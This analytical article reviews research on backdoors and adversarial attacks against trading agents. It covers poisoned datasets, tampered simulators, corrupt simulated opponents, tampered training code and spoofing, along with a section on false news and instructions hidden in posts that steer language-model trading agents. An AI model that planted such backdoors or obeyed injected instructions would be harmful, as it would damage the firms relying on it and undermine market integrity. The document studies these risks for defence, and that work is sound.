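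Gong and colleagues altered 10 per cent of the records and tested nine offline learning methods on three simulated robots and a driving task. In normal conditions, the poisoned agents performed only 3.4 per cent worse on average. When the trigger was present for 5 per cent of the time steps, their performance fell by 47 to 65 per cent, depending on the task, and none of the nine methods was immune. The researchers assume that developers test agents only in normal conditions before deploying them, as they would in a backtest.

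In *CS-GBA*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) altered only 5 per cent of the records, choosing those that affect learning most. They tested three simulated robots. The table gives the average return of agents trained with CQL, a method that avoids actions missing from the data:

| How often the trigger appears | Two-legged walker | Running robot | One-legged hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,430 | 4,726 | 1,941 |
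| Every 50 steps | 3,176 | 4,266 | 1,930 |
| Every 20 steps | 3,166 | 3,669 | 1,377 |
| Every 10 steps | 452 | 2,873 | 33 |

For the walker, a trigger every 10 steps cut the return by 87 per cent, but one every 20 steps cut it by only 8 per cent. That difference would matter to an attacker who has to pay each time the trigger appears. The figures won't apply directly to trading, because the walker may be unable to continue after a fall, and an attacker in a market might need only one well-timed order.

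Poisoning more records can also make the attack easier to detect. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the share of poisoned records to 10 per cent, the walker's normal return fell from 3,430 to 2,382, a drop that a developer would probably notice.

A newer attack can hide the backdoor even from a developer who tests with the trigger. In *UBA-ORL*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), the attacker contributes a second batch of records that pairs the same trigger with good actions, and the effects of the two batches largely cancel out during training. The attacker then asks the owner of the dataset to delete the second batch, as privacy rules sometimes allow. Once the owner has removed that batch's influence from the model, the backdoor emerges. The backdoor was not perfectly hidden, since in one case the trigger cut the agent's return by 26 per cent before the deletion. Suppliers of market data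 also withdraw and correct records, so a similar attack is conceivable there.

BAFFLE and CS-GBA did not use trading data, and nobody seems to have published a test of a backdoor in a fixed trading dataset. Researchers still usually test other kinds of backdoor on games too. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports almost 100 per cent success on 12 Atari games.

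Bought price data also differ from these datasets in that they contain no actions or rewards. The attackers in BAFFLE and CS-GBA write false actions and rewards into the records, but here the firm's own program works them out during training. Someone who alters the price file can only change the market data, for example by making prices rise after the trigger so that buying seems profitable. The agent would then learn the false pattern in the same way as it learns real ones. This might work, unless the firm compares the file with another supplier's.

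A firm's records of its own past trades contain states, actions and rewards, so the published attacks on datasets are a better guide to what an employee with access to those records could do than to what a data supplier could.

### What "Trading Devil RL" tested

The preprint *Trading Devil RL* (Mengara, 2024) seems from its title to provide the missing trading test. It presents a "backdoor attack via stock market" and reinforcement learning, and discusses risks to the language models that banks and investment funds use.

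Mengara, however, ran the experiments on seven speech-recognition models, using TIMIT, a set of recordings of 630 people reading ten sentences each. Altered recordings made all seven models choose the attacker's label 100 per cent of the time, and the models' accuracy on normal recordings was between 94.7 and 99.1 per cent.

The preprint attacks models that classify audio recordings, not trading agents, and it uses no market data. The routines that generate the trigger, a sound, use equations for order execution, interest rates and fluid flow, as well as reinforcement learning. Mengara doesn't report how accurate the models were without the backdoor, so the results cannot show whether the attack preserved their normal performance.

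No experiment supports the claim that the attack would transfer to other critical applications, so the preprint is at most evidence about speech recognition.

### Could a trigger appear in a real market?

In the Bitcoin test, Rathbun and colleagues gave the agent an extra yes-or-no input as the trigger and set it to "yes" when they wanted the agent to take their chosen action. They avoided changing a price or volume because the chosen action might then have been the right response to the new figures. This made for a clean experiment, but an outside trader could not set such an input. In a real market, the trigger would have to consist of prices, trades or waiting orders.

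Developers rarely train on raw data, so a planted trigger has to survive data cleaning. If the trigger is a particular series of order sizes, it disappears when a developer converts the orders into one-minute price bars. If it is an extreme price, a filter for faulty data may remove it. The trigger must also look the same to the agent in live trading as it did in training, after the firm has processed its live data. A data supplier would have to guess how each customer processes data, while an employee of the firm could look it up.

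A backdoor's trigger needs to be rare in normal trading so that it seldom occurs by chance. An agent that makes one decision a second during US trading hours makes about 5.9 million decisions a year. If the trigger occurs by chance at one decision in 10,000, it will set off the backdoor about 590 times a year, and the agent's normal results may suffer. At one in a million, the backdoor would go off about six times a year.

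Some researchers have studied triggers that could occur naturally. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, planted them in agents for three common test environments. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) describes such triggers as conditions that fit the environment but are extremely rare in it, and notes that there has been little research on them. In a market, an attacker could wait for such a condition at no cost, but could not choose when the agent misbehaves.

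To trigger hidden behaviour, an attacker must control enough of what the agent observes. In trading, other traders' orders are most like an opponent's moves in a game. *BACKDOORL* (2021) uses an opponent's actions as the trigger and names trading systems among those at risk. Liu and colleagues' attack also works through an opponent. They corrupted 3 per cent of the training data, and the attack's success rate peaked at over 90 per cent.

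But a market has many more participants than a two-player game, and their orders would interfere with the attacker's signal. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes a similar problem with robots, where a fixed trigger is often unreliable because the attacker does not control the robot's other inputs. Aiden, RBC's execution agent, observes several hundred features, and an outside trader can influence only some of them.

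In the earlier square-root law example, moving a share's price by 10 basis points took 1 per cent of its daily volume. If investors trade a billion dollars of the shares each day, the attacker has to buy 10 million dollars' worth, at an average of 6.7 basis points above the starting price. If the price then falls back to two-thirds of its peak rise before the attacker sells, the attacker loses about 6,700 dollars on the round trip, plus the spread.

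If the backdoor makes the agent sell 10,000 shares, each worth 50 dollars, at 10 basis points below that value, the attacker gains at most 500 dollars. To break even, the attacker would need an agent with at least 14 times as much to sell, or several firms whose agents have the same backdoor.

A pattern of small trades would be much cheaper. Buying and selling 100 shares across a two-cent spread costs two dollars. But this kind of pattern is also the most likely to be interrupted by other traders or erased by data cleaning.

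Someone willing to pay for such orders may not need a backdoor. *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (2023) studies how to manipulate trading agents without one.

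## Can a tampered simulator plant hidden behaviour?

SleeperNets, the attack that planted a backdoor in a Bitcoin agent, only works if the attacker can rewrite the agent's training records. A simulator's developer usually can't rewrite the records of people who download it, but may not need to. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Daze, which plants backdoors by changing only how the simulator responds to the agent, without reading or altering rewards. Daze worked in Atari games and robot simulations, and the hidden behaviour carried over to two real robots. Nobody seems to have tried it on a trading agent.

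### How Daze teaches obedience

Robot simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet receive an action and return the new state of the robot and its surroundings. The agent's developer often computes the reward separately. In that case, someone who tampers with the simulator doesn't know what task the agent is learning and can't add a false reward for the behaviour they want to plant.

Daze instead relies on the fact that, in nearly all tasks, acting at random is worse than acting deliberately. The simulator occasionally shows the agent the trigger during training. If the agent responds with the attacker's chosen action, training continues as though the trigger had never appeared. If it does anything else, the simulator briefly replaces its actions with random ones, and the developer's own reward function then gives it a low score. Because the chosen action has no bad consequences in the simulator,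 the agent never learns how much harm it would do in real use.

The pressure on the agent in state $s$ is the difference

$$\Delta(s) = V_{\text{control}}(s) - V_{\text{random}}(s)$$

where $V_{\text{control}}$ is the total reward it can expect if it stays in control, and $V_{\text{random}}$ is what it can expect if it first spends some time acting at random.

Rathbun and colleagues proved, assuming that random behaviour is never part of an optimal policy, that every optimal policy in the tampered simulator takes the attacker's action whenever the trigger is present and is also optimal for the original task when the trigger is absent. Training the agent more thoroughly therefore pushes it towards both of the attacker's aims. As with SleeperNets, real training may not find an optimal policy.

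The assumption doesn't have to hold in every state. A robot choosing between two equally long routes loses nothing by picking at random, but it soon reaches a point where a random move would make it do worse. Any positive $\Delta$ is enough in theory, but its size matters a lot in practice. On a simulated one-legged robot, the agent obeyed the trigger 86 to 94 per cent of the time with the researchers' standard punishment, but only 25 to 40 per cent with the mildest one.

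### Games, simulated robots and real ones

The table shows averages over five training runs. Scores can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Obeys the trigger | Score without the trigger | Score of a clean agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| One-legged hopper | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Robot arm | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Breakout | 97.6% | 466 | 477 |
| Q*bert | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
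| Pac-Man | 99.4% | 592 | 629 |
| Frogger | 99.9% | 480 | 380 |

The differences in normal score are mostly within the variation between runs, so a developer testing these agents without the trigger would have little reason to suspect them. The trigger appeared in 1 per cent of training steps on the robot tasks and 0.3 per cent in the games.

On the three robot tasks, Daze did far better than two attacks that do alter rewards. One of them, SleeperNets, never had a success rate above 8 per cent. But both attacks were designed for agents that pick from a short list of actions, and Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them to robots that choose from a continuous range. In the games, SleeperNets succeeded every time.

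The agents in the table learned with PPO. Daze also worked against a Q-network, the kind of agent that Espana and colleagues trained to execute orders. Its success rate was 96.5 per cent in Q*bert and 74.1 per cent in Breakout. Showing the trigger more often raised the Breakout rate to 90.1 per cent.

For the real-world test, the researchers trained one robot to let another vehicle pass before crossing an intersection, and a second robot to carry a ball on a plate to a table. The trigger was a foam cross hanging in view of the robot's camera. When the cross was there, the first robot drove into the other vehicle, and the second spun left, hit a wall and dropped the ball.

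The trigger worked on these policies 92.3 and 93.2 per cent of the time in simulation. The evidence from the real robots is videos and speed records, with no success rate, so it shows that a backdoor can survive the move to hardware but not how reliably. The researchers had also made the simulated rooms nearly identical to the real ones, but a trading firm can't make the market match its simulator.

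### Do random trades hurt enough?

Rathbun and colleagues call their assumption fairly weak because it excludes only the unusual tasks in which random behaviour is as good as any other. That is hard to dispute for robots, but trading may be close to an exception. No experiment has settled this, so the argument that follows rests on reasoning.

*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) examined almost two years of hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies. It divided the variance of two-hour returns by twice the variance of one-hour returns, a ratio that equals 1 if consecutive returns are uncorrelated. The ratios ranged from 1.010 to 1.017, statistically indistinguishable from 1. *Are Random Trading Strategies More Successful than Technical Ones?* (Biondo, Pluchino and colleagues, 2013) found no correlation on average in four share indexes over roughly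 15 to 20 years, but found some within shorter periods.

When returns are this hard to predict, an agent that trades at random loses little apart from its trading costs. Suppose an agent decides each hour whether to hold cash or AAVE, one of the three cryptocurrencies, and pays 10 basis points each time it switches. If the simulator makes the agent's choices at random for five hours, the agent will switch about half the time and lose an average of 25 basis points compared with staying in cash.

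That loss is hard to see in any single case. AAVE's hourly returns have a standard deviation of 1.06 per cent, so the result of five hours of random holding varies by about 168 basis points. The number of cases needed before an average loss $\Delta$ stands out from noise $\sigma$ by two standard errors is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

which comes to about 180 here. If a switch cost only 1 basis point, it would be about 18,000.

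Even the larger number is small for a simulator. If the trigger appeared at 1 per cent of 10 million decisions, the agent would encounter it 100,000 times. A neural network learns less efficiently than this formula assumes, and its behaviour may settle into another pattern before a faint penalty has much effect. But unpredictable prices would probably slow the attack rather than prevent it.

The pressure disappears completely only if trading is free and no policy can beat chance, and nobody would have a good reason to train an agent for such a market. In any other market, random trading costs the agent its fees plus whatever its skill would have earned in the same period. A more skilful agent therefore has more to lose by disobeying, so it may be easier to corrupt in this way.

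The reward function also matters. Aldridge and colleagues divide each return by recent volatility and subtract a penalty for holding the asset during a crash. Volatility was partly predictable in their data even though returns were not, so a random position can lower this reward considerably while barely reducing average profit. On two of the three cryptocurrencies, one of their cautious agents learned to hold nothing. They regard this as a fault caused by a strong volatility penalty, but for that agent almost any random purchase would have been a mistake.

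Random actions do more direct harm in some trading tasks. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for the Continuous Electricity Market of Germany* (2021) compared ways for a wind park to sell its power. Random trading did worse than the trained agent and all three simple rules. The timing of random actions would also matter for the agent selling 10,000 shares in 30 minutes. It could make up for a few random minutes at the start, but random actions just before the deadline might leave shares unsold and incur the penalty.

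Trading records may also make this kind of tampering easier to catch. A simulated account should follow exactly from its trades, whereas a robot's movements follow only loosely from its commands because wheels slip and joints wobble. If an agent orders nothing and its holding falls by 400 shares, a developer who compares orders with holdings will find the discrepancy. The comparison is less conclusive for limit orders, which can go unfilled for ordinary reasons.

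### Who calculates the reward?

An attacker who tampers with a trading simulator might not need Daze, because trading environments often include the reward, whereas MuJoCo leaves it to the user. FinRL-Meta follows the Gym conventions, in which the function that advances the market also returns the reward. A sample environment in *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026) does this, and its reward is the change in the agent's account value. *Dynamic Datasets and Market Environments for Financial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise defines the reward for trading shares and managing portfolios as the change in total asset value.

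A few examples can't show how common this is, and a careful firm can replace the reward function with its own. But that function would still calculate profit from the prices and completed trades that the simulator reports, so an attacker who controls those figures would have considerable influence over the reward without changing the formula.

This gives a tampered trading environment more power than Daze assumes. It has less power than SleeperNets because it must supply each reward as the agent acts and can't wait for the episode to end. TrojDRL's fixed bonuses don't require waiting, and they still worked 97.5 per cent of the time in the Bitcoin test.

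That figure is the closest available evidence on a tampered trading environment, but it is indirect because the attacker in that test worked from inside the training process and used an artificial trigger. Still, it suggests that such an attack would probably work in simulation. A firm could catch a crude version by recalculating each reward from the agent's cash, shares and the market price. An environment that reported false prices and then calculated the profit from them correctly would be much harder to catch.

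### An opponent that loses on purpose

An attacker could supply one of the simulator's participants without changing the simulator's rules. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, this participant is an opponent that makes only permitted moves and loses on purpose when the agent responds to its signal. Liu and colleagues call this the Supply-Chain Backdoor (SCAB) attack.

The main tests used three two-player Atari games. The opponent was set to give its signal 3 per cent of the time during training. The table shows the results for agents trained with PPO. The agents with a short memory saw only the last ten frames, while the others could retain information from further back.

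| Game | Success, short memory | Success, longer memory | Longer-memory agent's score: no signal | Signal 10% of the time | Signal 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 34.4% | 48.0% | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Boxing | 35.0% | 91.3% | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |
| Surround | 67.3% | 83.2% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

The paper's headline figures, a success rate above 90 per cent and a fall of over 80 per cent in the agent's returns, come from its most favourable conditions. Only Boxing agents with a longer memory had a success rate above 90 per cent. Their score fell by 84 per cent when the signal took up 30 per cent of the game, but by 18 per cent when it took up 10 per cent.

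Memory helps the attack because the agent has to connect its response to a reward that comes later. Developers may add memory to make a trading agent more robust, as Yang and Xu did with their market maker, but this can also help the attack.

The attack might be detectable in some cases, although Liu and colleagues consider it stealthy because the agent's learning curves looked normal. In one version of Pong, agents trained against the corrupt opponent later scored 15.3 against an honest player, compared with 18.9 for clean agents. A developer might have noticed this difference, but would have needed a second agent trained against a trusted opponent for comparison.

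Agents that also trained against other opponents remained vulnerable. In Surround, 128,000 further training steps against normal players cut the attack's success rate only from 83.2 to 69.5 per cent.

#### Ready-made traders

Simulated exchanges often include their own simulated traders. Liu and colleagues cite ABIDES, a simulator developed by Byrd and colleagues, as an example of an environment that developers download, and they name automated trading as a sensitive use. They tested neither ABIDES nor automated trading, so the comparison below is also an inference.

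An attacker's code would look less suspicious in a market simulator than in a game. The game's corrupt opponent has to track its score and switch between behaviours, which takes more than a plain neural network, so Liu and colleagues had to package extra code with it. The traders in ABIDES are already programs, so code in them would not be surprising. A simulated trader can also sell too cheaply as often as the attacker likes, because it loses only simulated money.

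The attack is harder when there are many participants. A boxer has one opponent, who determines nearly everything that happens next. In a simulation with a thousand traders, a single corrupt one would supply few of the orders that the agent sees, and other traders would often take its generous offers before the agent could. Liu and colleagues did report similar results in a version of Pong with four players, but that is far fewer than a thousand. They also found the attack more effective in games where the players interact closely, whereas an agent trading a popular share interacts closely with hardly any other trader.

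The risk is greater when one supplier provides a large part of the simulated market. A market-making agent that practises against one or two competitors is in much the same position as the boxer. A supplier of the whole simulator controls every trader in it and could coordinate them.

Someone would then have to give the signal in the real market. In the games, the signal was the attacker doing nothing for four steps in a row. An agent couldn't detect one inactive trader among thousands, so an attacker in a market would need to place a pattern of actual orders, with the costs and interference described in the previous section. SCAB is also of little use against an agent trained on replayed records, because the traders in a recording can't respond to what the agent does.

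### What it means to survive retraining

An attacker can also tamper with the training program itself. Vyas and colleagues corrupted the component that stores an agent's experience while it learns. Unlike Daze and SCAB, this attack, TrojanentRL, does alter rewards. They tested it on six Atari games:

| Game | Takes the attacker's action when triggered | Loss of score when triggered | Normal score, relative to a clean agent |
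|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 23% | 78% | 98% |
| Breakout | 30% | 41% | 98% |
| Q*bert | 31% | 71% | 90% |
| Seaquest | 97% | 99% | 76% |
| Pong | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Beam Rider | 100% | 92% | 91% |

In half of the games the agent took the attacker's chosen action less than a third of the time, yet the trigger still reduced its score by 41 to 78 per cent. An attacker who only wants a rival's trading agent to trade badly therefore doesn't need it to obey, though one who wants it to sell on cue does. However, the 24 per cent drop in performance on Seaquest without the trigger would give a careful developer a reason to investigate.

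Vyas and colleagues argue that this backdoor survives full retraining, but they did not test this in a separate experiment. Their argument is convincing as long as the firm reuses the corrupt component. If the firm installed a clean component and trained a new agent from scratch, the backdoor should disappear.

The source of a backdoor matters to trading firms that retrain their agents regularly. If it came from one altered batch of price data, it would probably disappear once the firm stopped training on that batch. If it came from the training code, a tampered simulator, or a corrupt trader inside the simulator, each scheduled retraining would plant it again. The firm might then see the same strange weakness in several generations of agents and wrongly blame the market.

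A firm that suspects a backdoor therefore has to find its source before retraining. Replacing the data while keeping the simulator and the code may not remove it. Even a clean training process offers no protection if someone alters the finished agent. Vyas and colleagues altered finished agents without access to any training data, and the trigger worked at least 99 per cent of the time in all six games.

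## Can others exploit a trained agent once it is trading?

Other traders can exploit a trained agent, at least in simulated markets. However, the attackers in the 2021 and 2023 studies described below lost money. Most of the weakness comes from reacting to information that others can change, which hand-written trading programs also do. Training on public sources increases the weakness, because an attacker can use the same sources to train a copy of the agent and practise on it.

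### Practising on a copy

Other traders can't see an agent's code or parameters. But if its developer used a public simulator such as ABIDES, widely available data such as LOBSTER and a standard learning method such as PPO, an attacker can train a similar agent the same way. The attacker can then privately test the copy on millions of order books, find out what makes it buy or sell, and try to recreate those conditions in the real market.

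Suppose a copy of the agent that sells 10,000 shares tends to sell heavily when many more shares are waiting on the sell side than on the buy side. The attacker posts a buy order at 49.99 and a much larger sell order at 50.01, intending to cancel the sell order. If the real agent reacts by selling, and the attacker buys 400 of its shares at 49.99 and later resells them at 50.00, the attacker makes 4 dollars. This is spoofing, which is illegal, and the gain is tiny. But the agent makes 30 decisions in each sale, so the attacker may be able to repeat the trick, and if several firms trained their agents on the same sources, the same false order might make all of them sell.

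An attacker could also use a simulator's faults to predict how an agent trained in it will trade. The agent that Coletta and colleagues trained in LOBGAN learned to post a large buy order when it already held many shares, because this pushed up the simulated price. Anyone else who trained an agent in LOBGAN could discover this strategy, wait for such an order in a real market, and sell to the agent that placed it.

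A copy is only an approximation, because the attacker has to guess the firm's inputs and reward. Even agents trained identically can differ. Yang's five agents, which differed only in their random seeds, had very different results during the 2025 tariff shock. An attacker could train many copies and keep only the tricks that fool most of them, but has much less information for building those copies if the firm trains on proprietary data.

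The 2023 study *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* cites earlier work in which attacks carried over between video-game-playing agents trained in the same environment. Nobody seems to have measured how well an attack carries over between trading agents that share a public source.

### A market maker and its imitator, 2021

*Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) was an early test of attacking through a stand-in model. The simulated market had 40 investors and one market maker, which followed a hand-written rule. If the waiting buy orders totaled more shares than the waiting sell orders, it raised both of its quotes by a fixed percentage, and otherwise it lowered them. Because the rule ignored the size of the imbalance, a few small orders could reverse the direction in which the quotes moved when the book was nearly balanced.

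The attacker didn't know this rule and saw only the anonymous order book. It trained a simple model to predict from the book whether the price would rise or fall next, on the assumption that whatever fooled this model would also mislead the market maker. The model's inputs $x$ were 80 numbers, the prices and volumes at 20 levels on each side. The attacker then calculated the change to the book that would most increase the model's error $L$:

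$$\delta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L\right)$$

The attack moves each input by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction makes the prediction worse. A trader can't change every number in the order book, so the attacker ignored the prices and used only the directions for the volumes. At each level, it added a buy or sell order for one lot. Most levels already held 16 to 19 lots.

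The market maker's average profit fell from 177,000 to about 119,000. However, a trader who placed similar orders at random cut it to about 126,000, doing nearly nine-tenths as much damage without a model. The attacker lost about 50,000 on average, and part of the benefit went to the other investors, whose average loss fell from 4,000 to 2,000.

### Three trained agents, 2023

In the 2023 study, researchers trained three trading agents in ABIDES to serve as victims: a standard agent, an ensemble that used whichever of three learning methods was performing best, and an agent developed by an industrial partner. They then trained an attacker to trade against each one. The attacker saw the ten best prices on each side of the order book, the waiting volumes and some common price indicators. It also saw each decision the victim made and the profit from it, but not the victim's code, parameters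 or training method.

This is still more than an outsider would normally know. The researchers say that many platforms publish traders' decisions, but an anonymous order book doesn't show which orders are the victim's. The attacker's reward also depended on how much its orders changed the probability the victim's network assigned to the victim's chosen action, and that probability exists only inside the network. An attacker in a real market would have to get it from a copy of the network, and the study did not test one.

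The table shows averages over three market set-ups, each with about 50 simulated trading days.

| Victim | Cut in the victim's returns | Attacker's loss, as share of its budget | Share of victim's losses from trading directly with the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 87.9% | 16.7% | 15.6% |
| Ensemble | 74.5% | 25.9% | 14.6% |
| Industrial agent | 66.8% | 40.0% | 12.4% |

The researchers conclude that the attacker spent much less than its victims lost, but the two columns don't seem to measure the same thing. The victim's figure appears to be a share of the profit it would have made (in one case it exceeded 100 per cent), while the attacker's is a share of its whole budget. Both traders started with the same budget, so if the standard agent would have earned 2 per cent that day, the attack cost it about 1.8 per cent of its budget and cost the attacker 16.7 per cent. The standard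 agent would have to earn 19 per cent a day for the losses to be equal. An attack like this makes sense only for someone who gains in another way, for example by driving a rival out of the market.

Most of the damage did not come from the victim's trades with the attacker. The researchers think the attacker made the order book unlike anything the victim had seen in training, which would tie the weakness to pre-training. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how unusual the order book had become. They also didn't compare the attacker with a trader placing equally large orders at random, the comparison that made Miot's attack look much weaker.

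### What spoofing costs traders who read the book

Spoofing has worked in real markets. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao with fraud and manipulation over orders worth about 200 million dollars, which he had allegedly changed 19,000 times before cancelling them. *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts his profit at 40 million dollars.

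To find out who pays for this, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, simulated markets with two kinds of trader. Some ignored the order book and relied on their own estimate of the asset's value. Others also used recent orders to judge which prices were likely to be accepted. For a buyer, the estimated chance that a bid at price $P$ will trade is

$$f(P) = \frac{T + A}{T + A + R}$$

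$T$ is the number of recent buy orders at $P$ or lower that traded, $A$ is the number of sell orders at $P$ or lower, and $R$ is the number of buy orders at $P$ or higher that failed to trade. If $T + A$ and $R$ are both 10, the estimate is 50 per cent. A spoofer then keeps a buy order for 200 shares just above $P$. If the buyer eventually counts all 200 as failed bids, $R$ rises to 210 and the estimate drops to about 5 per cent. The buyer concludes that the market has moved up and bids higher.

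The spoofer in these simulations kept its buy order for 200 shares one tick below the best bid. In markets with 28 traders, those who read the book lost a combined 184 units of profit, about 1 per cent of the most that all traders together could have gained. Traders who ignored the book gained 19. With 65 traders, those who read the book lost 238, or about 0.5 per cent, and those who ignored it gained 40.

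Ignoring the order book is usually the worse choice. When Wang and colleagues allowed only strategies that ignored it, traders' combined profit was generally lower and prices were less accurate. With a spoofer present, fewer traders read the book, but in most of the markets some still did because they earned at least as much that way. Ignoring only part of the book cost traders little. Those who ignored orders at the best prices earned 1.2 to 1.5 per cent less, while those who ignored the second-best level, where the spoofer placed its orders, had no measurable loss in a market without a spoofer.

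The spoofer's gains were modest too. A manipulator who bought one share, waited and resold it made 206.1 units with spoofing and 201.8 without in the smaller market, and 50.5 with and 46.3 without in the larger one. Even these gains came from a simulation that favored the spoofer, which could always move its large order before anyone traded with it.

Attackers can do better if they also train in a simulator. Gu and colleagues used PPO to teach a spoofer where to price its genuine sell order, and after 2,500 simulated sessions it outperformed the fixed strategy of Wang and colleagues. Spoofing was much less profitable in markets with plenty of waiting orders, where the spoofer traded more like everyone else, so an agent trading a thinly traded asset is an easier target. Gu and colleagues trained and tested their spoofer in the same simulator, so it may have learned some of the simulator's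 errors.

A firm's agent could fall victim to another firm's agent without anyone having planned an attack. *Spoofing and Manipulating* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024) found that learning algorithms can end up manipulating the order book through a series of actions that are each harmless on their own, and that conditions on Nasdaq favour this.

### Speculators who exploit trend followers

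Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji modeled a larger-scale version of this problem, in which several learning agents profit together from investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The learning agents are informed speculators, who receive news about the asset's value. The model also includes arbitrageurs, who trade against wrong prices but have limited means to do so.

Suppose good news raises a share's value from 50 to 51 dollars. If speculators only competed, they would buy until the price reached 51. In the simulations, they keep buying and push the price above 51, which attracts the trend followers. The speculators then sell to the trend followers at, say, 53, before the price falls back to 51. The same scheme works in reverse after bad news.

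*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) explains why such a scheme should be hard to keep together. Once the price is far too high, each speculator is tempted to sell before the others. If one of them breaks from the plan early, no large bubble forms, which makes that speculator difficult to punish. The agents nevertheless learned to coordinate without communicating. Each changed its behaviour when the price crossed certain levels, so they could tell from the price whether the others were keeping to the plan.

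This required both strong trend following and agents that plan ahead. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, contrasts these agents with simpler learning agents that only react to past results and did not behave this way. When trend following was strong, the speculators' trading made prices considerably less stable.

Goldstein argues that these experiments should generalise to real markets better than experiments on people do, because an algorithm can't distinguish the laboratory from the field. But they may still generalise poorly, because an agent's behaviour also depends on the market it learned in, and real trend followers may stop following trends after a few losses.

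An agent trained on years in which trends usually continued could learn to trade like the trend followers in the model, which are not themselves trained agents. Anyone with the same price history could then estimate how strong a rise would make the agent buy.

### False news and compromised components

An attacker may not need to train a copy of an agent built on a language model, because the underlying model is often available to anyone who pays for it or downloads it. The attacker would still have to guess the instructions the firm gave the model.

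*Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, from August 2026, tested a trading system in which language-model agents divide the work. Analyst agents summarise news, social media and prices, researcher agents debate the case for buying, a trader agent proposes a decision, and a risk manager agent makes the final one. All of them ran on GPT-4.1, which was fairly old by then. The tests covered Bitcoin and four large technology companies over 61 trading days in early 2026, after the model's training data ended.

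One kind of attacker could only publish content online, and the other could tamper with the instructions or input of one agent inside the system. The success rates below exclude days on which the system would have made the attacker's preferred decision without the attack. The last column shows the average effect of one attempt on a portfolio of 100,000 dollars.

| Attack | Success, pushing to sell | Success, pushing to buy | Effect on portfolio |
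|---|---|---|---|
| False news articles | 21.8% | 19.1% | +$4 |
| Instructions hidden in social media posts | 29.8% | 24.0% | −$30 |
| Researcher told to argue for the attacker's choice | 41.9% | 53.3% | −$60 |
| Trader told to do the opposite of what the evidence supports | 18.0% | 13.8% | +$40 |
| Risk manager told to suspend its controls | 95.5% | 98.9% | −$43 |

The attack on the risk manager nearly always worked because that agent made the final decision and no other agent checked it. This is weak evidence about what outsiders could do, since anyone who can alter the risk manager's input has already broken into the system.

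The attacks that needed only web content are more worrying for a firm with good internal security. In the tests, a tenth of the items the analyst read were false or altered. An attacker would have to publish a lot to reach that share for Nvidia or Apple, but a handful of posts might be enough for a small company. Raising the share of false articles to 80 per cent increased the success rate for pushing the system to buy only from 19.1 to 30.6 per cent.

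Changing a decision often cost the victim nothing. The portfolio could not bet on falling prices, so an order to sell had no effect if it held no shares, and some of the forced decisions happened to turn out well. Repeated attacks did more damage. A simpler system, in which three analysts decided by majority vote, returned 12.3 percentage points more than holding the assets. Sustained false news that pushed the system to buy reduced that advantage to 0.3 points. These figures exclude trading costs.

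The vote protected the system well only against being pushed to sell. False news made it sell in 0.7 per cent of cases but made it buy in 44.2 per cent, because on many days one of the honest analysts already favoured buying and the deceived analyst's vote created a majority. Qwen3, the other model tested, chose to buy even more often without any attack, on very roughly two-thirds to 85 per cent of days depending on the system's design. An attacker who measures a widely used model's bias towards buying or selling learns which way systems built on it are easiest to push. Results for one model may not hold for another, though, as the design that best resisted an attack on GPT-4.1 was sometimes among the weakest on Qwen3.

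At least one case has been reported outside the laboratory. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* cites an AI Incident Database entry about a trading agent that allegedly sent 55.5 ether to an attacker in March 2025 after receiving fraudulent instructions. This would be direct theft, as in the software break-ins described earlier.

### Models that barely react

A program that ignores the market can't be misled by it, which seems to explain the main result of *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The study gave language models four versions of historical cryptocurrency prices. The first was unaltered. The second had random price noise of 2 per cent and occasional bursts of false volume. The third added misleading trends and false breakouts, in which the price briefly passes a level that traders watch. The fourth contained false signals aimed at popular trading rules. The score, out of 100, combines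 returns, risk and the share of winning trades.

| Model | Clean | Noise | False breakouts | False signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, including Grok 4.1 Fast | 32.7–33.3 | 32.0–33.9 | 33.0–33.5 | 32.1–34.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9 | 45.8 | 46.9 | 47.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |

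Eight of the 13 models scored about 33 whether or not the data was manipulated. The 13 include one model twice, with and without extended reasoning, which made no real difference to its trading. Yuan and colleagues think these eight models hardly traded or simply bought and held, so their stable scores are not evidence that they would resist manipulation if they traded more actively.

Results from the five more active models also give little evidence that deliberate manipulation worked. Four of them scored higher with false signals than with clean data. Gemma 3, which had the best score on clean data, lost 28 points with random noise but only 7.5 with false signals. Much of this could be chance, since there were only six trading tasks and one run per model. The manipulation also cost nothing, because the researchers edited the price data instead of having to move a market.

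### How much of this comes from pre-training?

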